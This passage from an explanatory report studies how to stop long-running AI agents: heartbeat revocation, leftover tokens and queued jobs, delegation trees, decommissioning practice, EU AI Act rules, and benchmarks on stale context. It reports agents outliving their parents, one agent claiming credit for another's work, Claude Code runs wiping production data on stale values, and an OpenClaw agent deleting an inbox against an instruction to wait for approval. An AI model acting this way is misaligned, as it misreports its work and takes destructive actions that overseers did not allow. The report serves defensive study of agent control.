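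In larger trees, the service has to verify a signature for every level. If it checked only the immediate parent's heartbeat, a coordinator whose own parent had died could keep its sub-agents alive by continuing to sign. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the root cut off all the others within 16 seconds.

Deochake simulated lost heartbeats for 100 sub-agents over 100 rounds. At 1% loss, 0.01% of legitimate attempts failed, although no sub-agent missed two heartbeats in a row. The failures probably happened at start-up, before a sub-agent had received its first heartbeat. If each sub-agent made one attempt per round, 0.01% is one failure out of 10,000, which matches the one sub-agent that would, on average, miss its first heartbeat at 1% loss.

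Correlated failures were much worse. In a second simulation, agents passed the heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of the agents were cut off from the source, and 10.8% of all attempts failed however reliable the individual connections were. Forwarding to five others removed the failures.

A parent can also send heartbeats in advance to cover a short outage. At 10% loss, a buffer of three heartbeats reduced false refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. But a sub-agent can use those heartbeats after its parent has stopped, which could add about 30 seconds to the 40 seconds.

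### What products do by default

Some products set no limit until a developer adds one. TanStack's *Reaping & Retention (Advanced)* covers agents that run in sandboxes (isolated environments) and keep running after the user disconnects. TanStack supplies a clean-up function for them, but the developer has to schedule it. If the developer forgets, there is no warning, and the sandbox can cost money indefinitely.

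| Product | Default limit | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare agents | About 70 to 140 seconds without activity | Stored schedules wake the agent again |
| TanStack sandboxes after the user disconnects | None; 30 minutes in the example clean-up code | The clean-up function may never run |
| OpenClaw sub-agents, in the earlier guide | No limit on running time; OpenClaw archives the session after 60 minutes | A restart erases the archive timers |
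| Anthropic's recurring tasks in a Claude Code session | Seven days after creation | The task runs one last time when it expires |

How long an abandoned sandbox lasts depends on both its time limit and how often the clean-up function runs. With a 30-minute limit, it lasts about 31 minutes if the function sweeps every minute, but can last almost an hour if it sweeps every 30 minutes. Each of TanStack's sweeps handles at most 25 runs by default, so if 500 expire together, clearing them takes at least 20 sweeps. If a sweep fails to destroy a sandbox, later sweeps don't try again, and the failure appears only in the log. TanStack recommends basing the limit on how long the slowest 1% of tasks take, and suggests an hour for an agent that can work for 20 minutes.

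In Claude Code version 2.1.71, which the company Classmethod tested for its *Regular task automation*, recurring tasks expired after three days, to limit how long a forgotten one could keep running. The current seven-day limit still allows a task that runs every ten minutes to run about 1,000 times if the session stays open. Somebody who wants the task to continue has to create it again, so the limit works like a lease that a person renews once a week. For jobs that must keep running independently of a session, Anthropic recommends cloud or desktop scheduled tasks.

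### Short-lived workers or persistent sessions

Short time limits can keep agents from outliving their tasks. Bernstein's *ADR-005* (2026), the design record for a program that runs several coding agents in parallel, limits each agent to one to three tasks and, by default, 30 minutes. Unfinished tasks return to a queue. An agent with no more work exits, so the program doesn't have to work out whether a quiet agent is idle, stuck or dead.

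The choice followed a project of several days in which twelve agents ran with no set end time and only three worked reliably. Some stopped without notice when their tasks ran out, despite instructions never to sleep. One used about 50,000 tokens on 283 messages, mostly complaints about having no work, and contributed no code. Another claimed credit for a colleague's changes. When the agent that assigned tasks stopped, the whole project stalled.

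Bernstein calls this evidence definitive, but it comes from a single project using models from early 2026 at the latest. The idle workers and the stalled manager may also have resulted more from using an agent to assign tasks than from long sessions. In the new design, ordinary code assigns the tasks, and that change alone might have solved much of the problem.

Restarting adds little overhead by comparison. Each new agent needs 5 to 30 seconds and about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens to start. If the 85.5-hour run that Karten and colleagues report had used a new agent every 30 minutes, starting all 171 agents would have taken 14 to 86 minutes, less than 2% of the run, and at most about 855,000 tokens. Relearning could add more overhead, because each new agent has to reread the relevant files and may repeat an experiment that an earlier one had already ruled out.

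Cloudflare reasonably argues that persistent agents make sense because most of them spend nearly all their time waiting for people, tests or scheduled events. Its agents keep their records between runs, so they retain knowledge that a short-lived worker would lose, but they will also act on old schedules and old facts in those records.

Ending a worker after 30 minutes is fairly safe in Bernstein because each worker edits a separate copy of the code. If it stops halfway, the main version is unaffected and a replacement can start the task again. An agent stopped halfway through sending 200 invoices has no separate copy to discard, so its replacement needs a reliable record of which invoices have been sent.

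## Ending an agent's authority

An agent can still cause effects after its process stops, because many services check permission only when they accept a job and act on it later. A time limit that stops a worker, for example, may stop only its process. Invoices the worker has already handed to a mail system still go out, because the mail system checked the worker's permission when it accepted them and doesn't check again.

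*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang) treats ending an agent's authority as finding and closing everything that carries it. Each kind of carrier ends in a different way and usually in a different place.

| Carrier | How it can cause an effect later | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Any program with a copy can use it | Services refuse the token and any others derived from it |
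| Queued job | Another program picks it up | The queue deletes it, or the other program refuses it |
| Timer or scheduled job | It starts new work at a set time | The scheduler disables it and clears any runs already queued |
| Webhook (a web address that an outside service calls after an event) | The outside service calls it | The address stops accepting the call |
| Reservation | A later step turns it into a purchase | The seller releases it or refuses the purchase |
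| Right passed to another agent | That agent acts on it | The issuer revokes it, along with anything that agent passed on |

The release monitor left two of these behind, a token and a scheduled job. Revoking the token would have been enough, because the job presented it to the deployment system on every run. But revoking a token, making it short-lived or binding it to a heartbeat won't suffice for a job that runs under the scheduler's own credentials.

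### A shutdown that looked complete

Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which three signs of a successful shutdown are all genuine and the effect still happens. With invented details, it goes like this. A purchasing agent reserves 50 laptops from a supplier and puts a message in a queue, asking a remote worker to complete the order. The project then loses its funding, and the operator shuts the agent down:

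1. The operator cancels the task and receives confirmation.
2. The operator revokes the agent's token.
3. The agent's process exits.
4. The remote worker takes the message from the queue and turns the reservation into an order.

The queue had accepted the message before the shutdown began, so none of the first three steps affected it. The operator could also have cut off the remote worker, but if that worker buys equipment for another department, cutting it off would stop that department's orders too.

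### Zhu and Wang's protocol

The protocol aims for quiescence, the state in which a withdrawn authorisation can no longer cause any new external effect, while leaving other work alone. Zhu and Wang call the original authorisation a root. In the example, the root is the project's permission to buy laptops.

The first step is to retire the authorisation. A central ledger numbers each version of it. If the current version is 7, the ledger marks 7 as retired, and nobody can then issue, pass on or widen any right under it. In the same transaction, the ledger freezes a list of every service and channel reachable by work under version 7, and a list of the messages still in transit. This step alone doesn't block work that already has permission.

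The second step is to fence each provider. Every service on the list records the retirement in its own log and refuses any version 7 request that comes after that entry. The providers can't all do this at the same instant, so one may still accept effects after the ledger has retired the authorisation. It must issue a receipt for each of these, and for any effect that was already outstanding.

The third step is to account for messages between providers. Suppose the supplier reports that it has no pending orders. The queue then delivers the laptop order to the supplier and reports that it is empty. Both reports were true when made, but the supplier now has a pending order. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message its own identifier and require exactly one recorded outcome for each: a destination on the list accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Comparing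 totals would not be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

Finally, a verifier combines the providers' signed statements and returns one of three answers:

- *quiescent*, if every listed service has its fence and all the work and messages have an acceptable ending;
- *not quiescent*, if the evidence shows something still live, such as an open job or a message with no recorded ending;
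- *indeterminate*, if evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory.

Any job known to be open makes the answer "not quiescent", even if another provider hasn't replied. Waiting never changes a "not quiescent" or indeterminate answer to "quiescent". Having a separate indeterminate answer is the most useful part of the design for an ordinary operator, because a console that can show only "running" or "stopped" has to report indeterminate cases as one or the other.

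A result of "quiescent" rules out new effects, but it doesn't undo accepted ones or mean that every process has stopped. If the supplier accepted the laptop order before its fence went up, it can issue a receipt and the verifier can return "quiescent", but the laptops will still arrive. Cancelling the order would be a separate action, and somebody would need permission to take it.

### How far the tests and the proof go

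Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 scripted cases, and all had the expected outcome. Six ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate. The other six covered plain cancellation and invalid or repeated requests. A separately written checker confirmed every result. It also rejected 44 altered records, each given fresh checksums so that only its meaning was wrong.

The tests used a ledger stored in a file on one machine, and their "effects" were ledger entries, so the tests don't show that a company could get the necessary fences and receipts from its providers.

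The stronger result is a mathematical proof that the protocol never wrongly returns "quiescent" if nine assumptions hold. The most demanding are that the frozen list includes every route to an effect, that every provider on the list enforces its fence, and that every job carries a correct record of its authorisation. Guaranteeing that the protocol finishes requires two further assumptions, mainly that providers eventually respond and messages eventually reach an ending.

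A route missing from the list is more dangerous than a listed provider that doesn't respond. The verifier reports "indeterminate" when a listed provider doesn't respond, but it doesn't check unlisted routes, so it can return "quiescent" while one is open. The message boards that OpenAI's agents built out of a package repository were this kind of route.

Some services can't provide evidence of whether an agent left requests pending, even when everyone knows about those services. Suppose an outside service accepts delayed requests but offers no way to list them, block them or make them expire. If the agent left a request there that will take effect on Friday, everything the operator can observe until then is the same as if it had left nothing. A verifier that reports "quiescent" is wrong if the request exists, and one that never does so withholds a true answer if there is no request. Zhu and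 Wang prove that no method of analyzing the remaining evidence can avoid this problem, so the correct answer is "indeterminate".

Many ordinary services probably belong in this group for now. An operator can put a gateway such as Khan's in front of such a service, but that blocks only new requests. An expiry time helps if the service enforces it on accepted work as well as on the credential. Otherwise, the practical choice is to keep long-running agents from leaving delayed requests there.

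### Revoking a tree of delegations

Agents often pass authority to other agents, which can pass it on again. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs outside the language model, tracks these transfers and checks every action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a worker. The worker receives a grant of authority that specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data the worker may handle, the operations it may perform, where it may send results, and how many more times it may delegate. A grant can be narrower than the delegating agent's own grant, but not wider.

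When somebody revokes a grant, the monitor marks it and everything below it as revoked. Before allowing any action, the monitor checks that every grant in the chain back to the user is still active. The worker doesn't have to receive a message or cooperate. If it resumes an hour after the user cancelled the task and tries to send its summary, the monitor blocks the action.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this in five office workflows. In each, they cancelled the main agent's task and then had the worker attempt a transmission that would have been legitimate before the cancellation. DelegateGuard blocked all five. A fixed list of permitted destinations, a common way to restrict agents, allowed all five because the destinations were still on the list. Five cases are few, but the result follows directly from the rule, so the tests mainly confirm that the code implements it.

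A second test added one unneeded outside destination to the original grant, which let 30 of 45 attacks succeed while the grant was active. The other 15 attacks were attempts to act after revocation, and all of them failed. Revocation therefore still worked even though the grant was too broad.

The prototype has no expiry times, so a forgotten grant remains usable until somebody revokes it. An expiry time would be simple to add as another limit that children can only tighten. Like Khan's gate, the monitor can't control a worker that opens its own network connection, and it can't recall an action it has already approved.

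### A worker with two principals

Revoking everything below a grant is correct when each agent has one parent, but it goes wrong when a worker serves two principals (the people or agents it acts for). Suppose a release agent and a security agent share a log reader, which has passed some of its work to a parser. When the release is over, the release agent's delegation should end. Revoking everything below that delegation would also take the log reader and the parser away from the security agent. Revoking nothing below it would let them continue any work they still hold for the release agent.

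Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for who should lose authority. They draw the delegations as a graph *G*, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it has authorised. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point, then withdrawing a delegation *e* should remove

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

An agent loses its authority when every chain of authority leading to it ran through the withdrawn delegation. In the example, the log reader and the parser are both still connected through the security agent, so neither loses its authority. If the security agent had never used the log reader, both would have lost theirs.

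The opposite mistake can happen when a chain spans two companies. If the log reader belongs to the first company and the parser to the second, the first company's system may revoke the log reader but not the parser. The exact rule includes the parser, but somebody still has to deliver the revocation to the second company, and VERA leaves that to other systems.

Withdrawing two delegations at once can cause another error. Suppose the release agent and the security agent both withdraw their delegations to the log reader. If the system evaluates each withdrawal separately against the original graph, each calculation still includes the other delegation, so the log reader keeps authority that no agent now grants. The system has to remove both delegations from the graph before it works out which agents are still connected.

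Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Thirteen of the combinations included an agent with more than one parent. The exact rule preserved all 320 shared agents that still had another valid parent, while revoking the whole branch would have removed them. Because the runs repeat the same 25 combinations, they amount to 25 examples, and they don't show how common shared agents are in practice. In larger artificial graphs, branch revocation wrongly removed an average of 5.9 agents in the mildest setting (100 agents) and 79.7 in the worst (2,000 agents).

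The rule assumes that permission from any one parent is enough. It also determines only which agents keep their authority, even though an agent can hold several jobs at once. The log reader can correctly remain authorised by the security agent while its queue still contains a rollback order from the release agent. If the system checks only that the log reader is authorised, the old order will be carried out under the security agent's permission.

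Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording, for each job, every set of permissions that would be sufficient and which one the job is using. When an authorisation ends, each job that uses it must end too, unless another current permission covers exactly the same job. In that case, the system can move the job to that permission in a single step, which rechecks the permission and can't widen what the job may do.

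The log reading could continue under the security agent's permission, but the rollback would have to end because the security agent has no right to order one. A job that needed both permissions from the start would also have to end. Zhu and Wang's tests included one successful transfer and one job that was refused because it presented only one of the two permissions it required.

A principal may have permission for a job without wanting it done. The security agent, for example, may be allowed to read the logs of release 41 but have no use for them. Before moving a job to a new principal, the system should ask whether that principal wants it done, so that unwanted work doesn't continue under the new principal's authority.

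### Stopping, retiring and deleting

People use "shut down" for at least three different operations. L3M, an agent harness from Amazon, keeps them separate. In L3M, an agent is a name and a set of branches in a Git repository, the kind programmers use to store versions of code (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026). Its permissions, inbox, work and history are on separate branches, so L3M can delete one and keep the others.

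| State | Process | Permissions | Inbox, instructions and preferences | History and finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | None | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Retired | None | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Collected | None | Deleted | Deleted | Kept |

In L3M, a background program wakes a sleeping agent when a message arrives or a condition it was waiting for comes true. Retiring an agent, by contrast, deletes its permissions and working directory, after which nothing can run as that agent. If the agent has children, L3M retires them first, starting with the deepest descendants. Collecting the retired agent later removes its inbox and personal settings, but L3M still keeps the full record of what the agent did.

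These three states would look the same in a process list, although an agent that is asleep can act again at any time. Keeping the history is also useful because an operator may need it to find out what the agent left on other systems. Deleting everything at once can destroy that information, as happened with the deleted Codex folders.

L3M can delete only the permissions it issued. Eisenach and colleagues point out that an agent able to read an access key can copy it into a file and push the file to another server. That copy still works after the agent is retired, until the service that issued the key revokes the key.

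Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose that every agent platform have fixed rules for this clean-up. The platform would cancel outstanding tool calls, revoke tokens, close sessions and save a final audit record. If a call can't be cancelled, the record should include an action to make up for its effects or a limited plan for dealing with them. They haven't tested the proposal, but the last rule is sensible because it gives somebody a list of what is unfinished. If the record said only "terminated", a reader could assume that nothing was left to do.

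### Retiring agents in an organisation

The person who retires a company's agent is often not the one who set it up. This situation will be common, since a KPMG survey of more than 200 senior leaders at large US companies put adoption of AI agents at 53% in the second quarter of 2026. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* cites this figure and reports how practitioners take agents out of service.

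The work is much easier if the company prepared for it when it deployed the agent. An inventory should list each agent's purpose, credentials and scheduled jobs, the systems it can reach, and an owner who can say whether anyone still needs it. Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix told IT Brew that the tools companies already use to track their computers and software can also help find an agent's connections.

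Bourgault recommends reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity before switching it off, to learn who uses it and which other agents depend on it. This review reveals most unexpected uses, but a quarterly job may not have run in those 60 days. The scheduler's job list is a better place to look for such jobs.

Each agent should have its own key. If five agents share one, revoking it for the retired agent breaks the other four, so the company may leave it active. Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket, another company interviewed, says separate keys also let a company identify which agent is stuck in a loop and running up charges. Greene has used a credential broker, a program that gives agents access to services on request without revealing the keys to them, so they can't leave copies behind.

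Some access doesn't depend on a key that belongs to the agent. For example, a company may have set up Google Cloud to trust identities issued by Microsoft's Entra service, so that an agent registered in Entra can work in Google Cloud. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight warns that the company must also remove this trust setting, or someone else may be able to use it to gain access.

Owners change jobs or forget about their agents, so every agent also needs a date on which its access expires or somebody reviews it. A review date only triggers a reminder, which may go to someone who has left, so letting the credentials expire if nobody answers is safer. For an agent that keeps an important service running, the company would want a second contact and a warning well before that date.

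The practitioners disagree about how much to keep. Bourgault would deactivate the agent but archive its prompts, knowledge and settings, so that the company can bring it back quickly if something breaks. Pocknell describes removing every trace of the agent. L3M's separation suggests that a company could do most of both by removing all access immediately and keeping the records for a set period. The archive must not contain working keys, because restoring the agent would then also restore its authority without anyone's approval.

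### What official texts require

Most official guidance on stopping agents is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, recommends an inventory of AI systems, clear responsibility for deactivating those that behave outside their intended use, and procedures for decommissioning them safely. It was written for AI systems in general and doesn't cover queued work or delegated rights. The Australian report by Reid and colleagues recommends more specific controls for orphaned sub-agents. Zhu and Wang cite a non-binding August 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft distinguishes what revocation means at different stages of a task and doesn't treat a closed connection as the end of the task.

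The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on stopping don't apply yet and cover only "high-risk" systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a starting date of 2 August 2028. The amended *Article 113* applies the new dates to the part of the Act that contains both articles on stopping. The rules will probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to an ordinary coding agent.

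The current text of *Article 14* on the European Commission's site requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that people can oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to intervene or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state or mention credentials, queued jobs or sub-agents. A regulator could reasonably argue that a system isn't in a safe state while a harmful payment is still queued, but a provider could answer that the button only has to halt the system itself.

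The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which comes close to requiring a named owner. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk covered by the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so they would have to delay Pocknell's removal of every trace.

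Neither article sets out a general procedure for retiring a system or removing its credentials. The clearest example of a duty to stop when authorisation is missing is a narrow rule in Article 26 on police use of facial recognition and similar tools on recorded material. In some investigations, police can start a search and request authorisation up to 48 hours later. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must immediately stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to it.

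## Stale context: acting on what used to be true

An agent with valid authority can still do harm if its context is stale. A fact is stale if it was true when the agent observed it but false when the agent used it. At 13:00, the rollback job acted on instructions that the agent had written at 09:00. The text of the instructions had not changed, so rereading them would not have revealed the error.

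Two other faults can look like stale context. An agent may invent a fact that was never true, or it may overlook one that is still true and still in its context, as models do more often when the context is long. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers and losing track of a task over long contexts as separate weaknesses of language models.

These faults need different remedies. Checking an agent's answer against its transcript can expose an invented fact but not a stale one, because the transcript supports the stale fact. A shorter context may help a model that overlooks information, but it won't update the agent's copy of a file that somebody edited after the agent read it.

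### Four ways for context to go stale

| What happened | Example |
|---|---|
| The world changed | An agent reads that release 41 is live, and then somebody ships release 42 |
| An instruction was replaced or lost | A user says to delete nothing without approval, and compaction drops the condition |
| A stored memory lapsed | The memory file says that the user cycles to work, but the user has since broken a leg |
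| A background result arrived late | A sub-agent reports on the logs of release 41 after the operator has moved on to release 42 |

The agent's own work can also make its context outdated. According to tianpan.co's *The Stale World Model Problem in Long-Running Agents*, an error message that was useful at turn 5 can mislead the agent at turn 40, after the agent has fixed the fault.

A lost instruction is a borderline case because the user still wants the same thing. It counts as stale context because the context once correctly recorded what the user wanted and no longer does. A lapsed memory may become true again when the leg heals, so deleting it could also be a mistake.

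A late result can be accurate but no longer relevant. OpenClaw (2026) fixed a small case of this in February. The harness periodically wakes an agent to check for work. If the agent was busy, the harness used to queue the check and run it afterwards, which could produce duplicate replies. It now drops the check.

### How quickly facts expire

Suppose that relevant changes to a fact arrive at random and independently, at an average rate of λ an hour. Divide a wait of *t* hours into *n* short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about 1 − λ*t*/*n*, so the chance of no change in all of them is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*t*). The chance that the fact is outdated is therefore

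P(outdated) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

At 0.1 changes an hour, or one every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one change is about 10% after one hour, 55% after eight hours and 91% after a day.

Most actions depend on more than one fact. If an agent relies on ten independent facts, and each changes once every 100 hours on average, their combined rate is 0.1 changes an hour. After eight hours, there is a 55% chance that at least one is outdated, even though each is probably still correct.

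The formula is inaccurate when changes are not spread evenly over time. A rate of 0.1 an hour is 2.4 changes a day. If they all happen during an eight-hour working day, a fact the agent reads in the morning has a 91% chance of being outdated by evening. A fact it reads in the evening will still be correct the next morning.

Values can also change back. If a setting switches between two values an average of 0.1 times an hour, the chance that it differs from the original after eight hours is 40%. The formula gives 55% because it includes cases where the setting has switched back.

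A more dangerous exception arises when the change and the request have the same cause. If a company replaces an access key once a year, the formula gives a chance of about 0.01% that an hour-old reading is outdated. But if the company has just replaced the key because of a leak, and somebody asks for a new deployment script for the same reason, the old reading is outdated.

The formula also covers only the chance that a fact is outdated. Whether the agent acts on the outdated fact depends on whether it learns of the change and then uses the new value.

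### Changes that nobody announces

Rapoport (2026), in *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, tested what Claude Code does when its context doesn't reflect a change. Rapoport works for Backslash Security, which sells products for monitoring and restricting coding agents, so the company benefits from alarming results. But the report also includes cases in which the models did well.

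Each run had two steps in a single session. In the first, the agent read a configuration file. The file then changed in an ordinary way, such as through a saved edit or a switch to another branch, and the agent was not notified. In the second, the agent received a routine request that depended on the value it had read. No person was present to approve actions, so Claude Code's automatic permission check was the only safeguard. Rapoport scored the files that the agent produced or destroyed, not its account of what it had done. Each model made 12 attempts at each setup.

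| What changed | What counted as a failure | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting that requires users to log in went from off to on | Production settings with the login requirement off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| A new access key replaced a leaked one | The old key in a deployment script | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| The database moved to a new address | The old address in the connection code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
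| A branch switch pointed a reset script at the production database | Running the script | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In total, Sonnet acted on the old value in 31 of 48 runs and Opus in 28. Opus is the stronger model, but it was not consistently safer. Sonnet avoided the old key by never writing any key. In eight runs, it wrote a script that looks up the key when the script runs, so the script can't contain an outdated one. In the other four, it proposed this approach and asked before writing anything.

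In the database setup, the agent read that the configured database was the development database. After the branch switch, Rapoport asked it to tear down the development environment by noting the current branch, running the reset script and deleting temporary files. The request to note the branch was a clue, but Sonnet usually wiped the production data anyway. It then reported the damage instead of claiming success.

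In seven runs, Opus reread the configuration just before running the script, saw that it now pointed to production, and stopped. In the other five, it ran the script, discovered the error and restored the data from version control. The restore worked only because the "databases" were small text files in the code repository. A real production database would need its own backup.

Claude Code blocks the agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent read it. That check didn't apply here, because the agent took a value from one file and used it in another file or a command. Human approval might not have helped, since the person would have seen the name of the reset script but not which database it would clear.

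In control runs without a change, neither model wrote a wrong value. The samples are small, though. Ten failures in 12 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of about 52% to 98%, although repeat batches of two of the setups gave similar results.

The failure rates also apply only when a relevant change has just happened. If a setting has a 55% chance of being outdated, a failure rate of 10 in 12 would make the overall risk about 46%. Rapoport considers the measured rates a minimum, because the old value was still fresh in the agent's context. That isn't certain, since an agent that returns to a file after several hours may be more likely to read it again.

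### Using the old value after receiving the new one

Agents can also use an outdated value when the new one is already in their context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call this "stale binding". In their simplest test, a model reads a prompt that assigns the same variable one value after another, with unrelated lines in between, and must then give the current value.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect when the variable kept a single value. Its accuracy fell as the number of old values grew, even when prompt length stayed the same. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an old value of the right variable. GPT-4o and open models with about 70 billion parameters handled more updates but still made errors when there were 64 old values. They correctly answered every prompt of the same length that had no updates, so length alone could not explain the errors.

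Newer models do much better on this simple version. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues also set 24 procurement and scheduling problems in which the constraints changed along the way. Four reasoning models each found the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts, and the rest failed because of invalid or incomplete output or a service fault.

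Models still have difficulty working out the current state from a complex history. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 read warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then had to say what a slot now contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Opus's 22 failures were due to a limit on output length. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received only the final state.

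This test measures the ability to track a long series of operations as much as the handling of outdated facts, because a mistake on almost any operation can make the answer wrong. An agent with a shell could also write a short program to replay the log. A smaller test of 17 histories is closer to how agents usually work, starting a job and learning the outcome later. When operations took effect only after a later line confirmed them, Opus 4.8 answered 12 questions correctly. It answered 16 correctly when the log recorded each effect where it happened.

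### Where the new value goes

Guo and colleagues also examined what happens inside smaller open models when they answer with an old value. They trained a probe to pick the current value from 21 candidates. The probe is a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal numbers at the point where it produces its answer. On these wrong answers, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. When they shuffled the labels as a check, the figure was between 3.2% and 6.4%. The models had therefore kept information about the current value, even though they didn't use it in their answers.

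The likely cause lies in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next word. Guo and colleagues compared Qwen's attention to old values and to the current one. The old values' share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

A simplified mathematical model shows how old values can win together. Let *s*꜀ be the attention score of the current value, *s*₁ to *s*ₖ the scores of *k* old values, and *T* a constant that sets how strongly differences in score count. Then

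P(current) / P(any old value) = e^(*s*꜀/*T*) / (e^(*s*₁/*T*) + … + e^(*s*ₖ/*T*))

If the current value has twice the weight of each old one, it has a two-thirds chance of being chosen over a single old value. With four old values, that chance falls to one third, although the current value's score hasn't changed.

Guo and colleagues tested whether attention affects the answer by increasing it at the current value and reducing it at the old ones. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 88.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.4% to 81.4% in Mistral-7B. A cruder version, which applied the same adjustment to every prompt, barely helped Qwen2.5-14B.

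The adjustment is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical fix, because it needs access to the model's internals and a program that already has the right value. Such a program could also add a plain reminder of the current value before the question. The reminder raised Mistral's accuracy to 98.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B reached only 65.4%.

Repeating an old value can cause errors even when the text labels it as old. When Guo and colleagues moved such a mention closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case. A summary that carefully records past decisions could therefore confuse a weaker model. These experiments don't measure how often deployed agents make such errors, and the internal measurements cover only open models much smaller than the leading ones.

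### Memories that lapse without a correction

Those tests usually state each update outright, but people are often less explicit. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks for advice about a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan a commute by bicycle.

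Their benchmark contains 400 such scenarios, with conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both statements concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the rest, a change in one attribute undermines another, as the broken leg does with the commute. Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200:

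- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request with a false premise, such as a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
- an ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as a commute plan for the week.

The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over both kinds of scenario. The three systems in the lower half use GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

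| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| With LightMem, a memory system | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| With CUPMEM, the proposed memory system | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

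Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of any model without a memory system. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came out a month apart in early 2026, so age doesn't explain the gap between their scores. Newer models may do better than either.

Even Gemini usually accepted a false premise, although it could identify most of the same facts as outdated when asked directly. The false-premise results are harder to interpret because the request is the latest evidence about the user. If somebody says months after an injury that they ride every day, they may have recovered. An assistant that accepts this isn't necessarily making a mistake, though asking would be safer. The ordinary requests avoid this problem and are closer to what an agent has to do.

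Scenarios in which one attribute affects another were harder. On direct questions, Gemini scored 92% when both statements concerned the same attribute and 69% when they concerned different ones. Some of these scenarios require a long inference. In one, a user who has described life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant has to conclude that the user has moved.

Adding a memory system didn't necessarily help. Four of the five existing systems that Chao and colleagues tested scored lower than GPT-4o-mini did alone. The comparison somewhat favours the plain model, because its context window was too small for the full histories and the researchers removed unrelated conversations while always keeping the two that mattered.

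LightMem did best among the existing systems. For ordinary requests, it retrieved the new evidence in 67.8% of cases, but 78.6% of its answers were wrong even when that evidence was available. The errors began when LightMem stored the new information. It found the related old memory in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. Both versions stayed in storage, and the model had to work out later which one was current.

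CUPMEM makes that decision when new information arrives. A language model looks for old memories that the new information could affect, including indirectly, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. When the user asks a question, the system answers only from memories that are still active and rejects premises that depend on outdated ones.

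This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, but most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored 37.5%, compared with 63% for Gemini without a memory system. Marking a memory as outdated evidently doesn't ensure that the model will apply the change when it plans. Chao and colleagues tested CUPMEM only on their own benchmark, so it may do worse on others.

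### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began clearing out the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to wait for her approval. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident and describes her screenshot.

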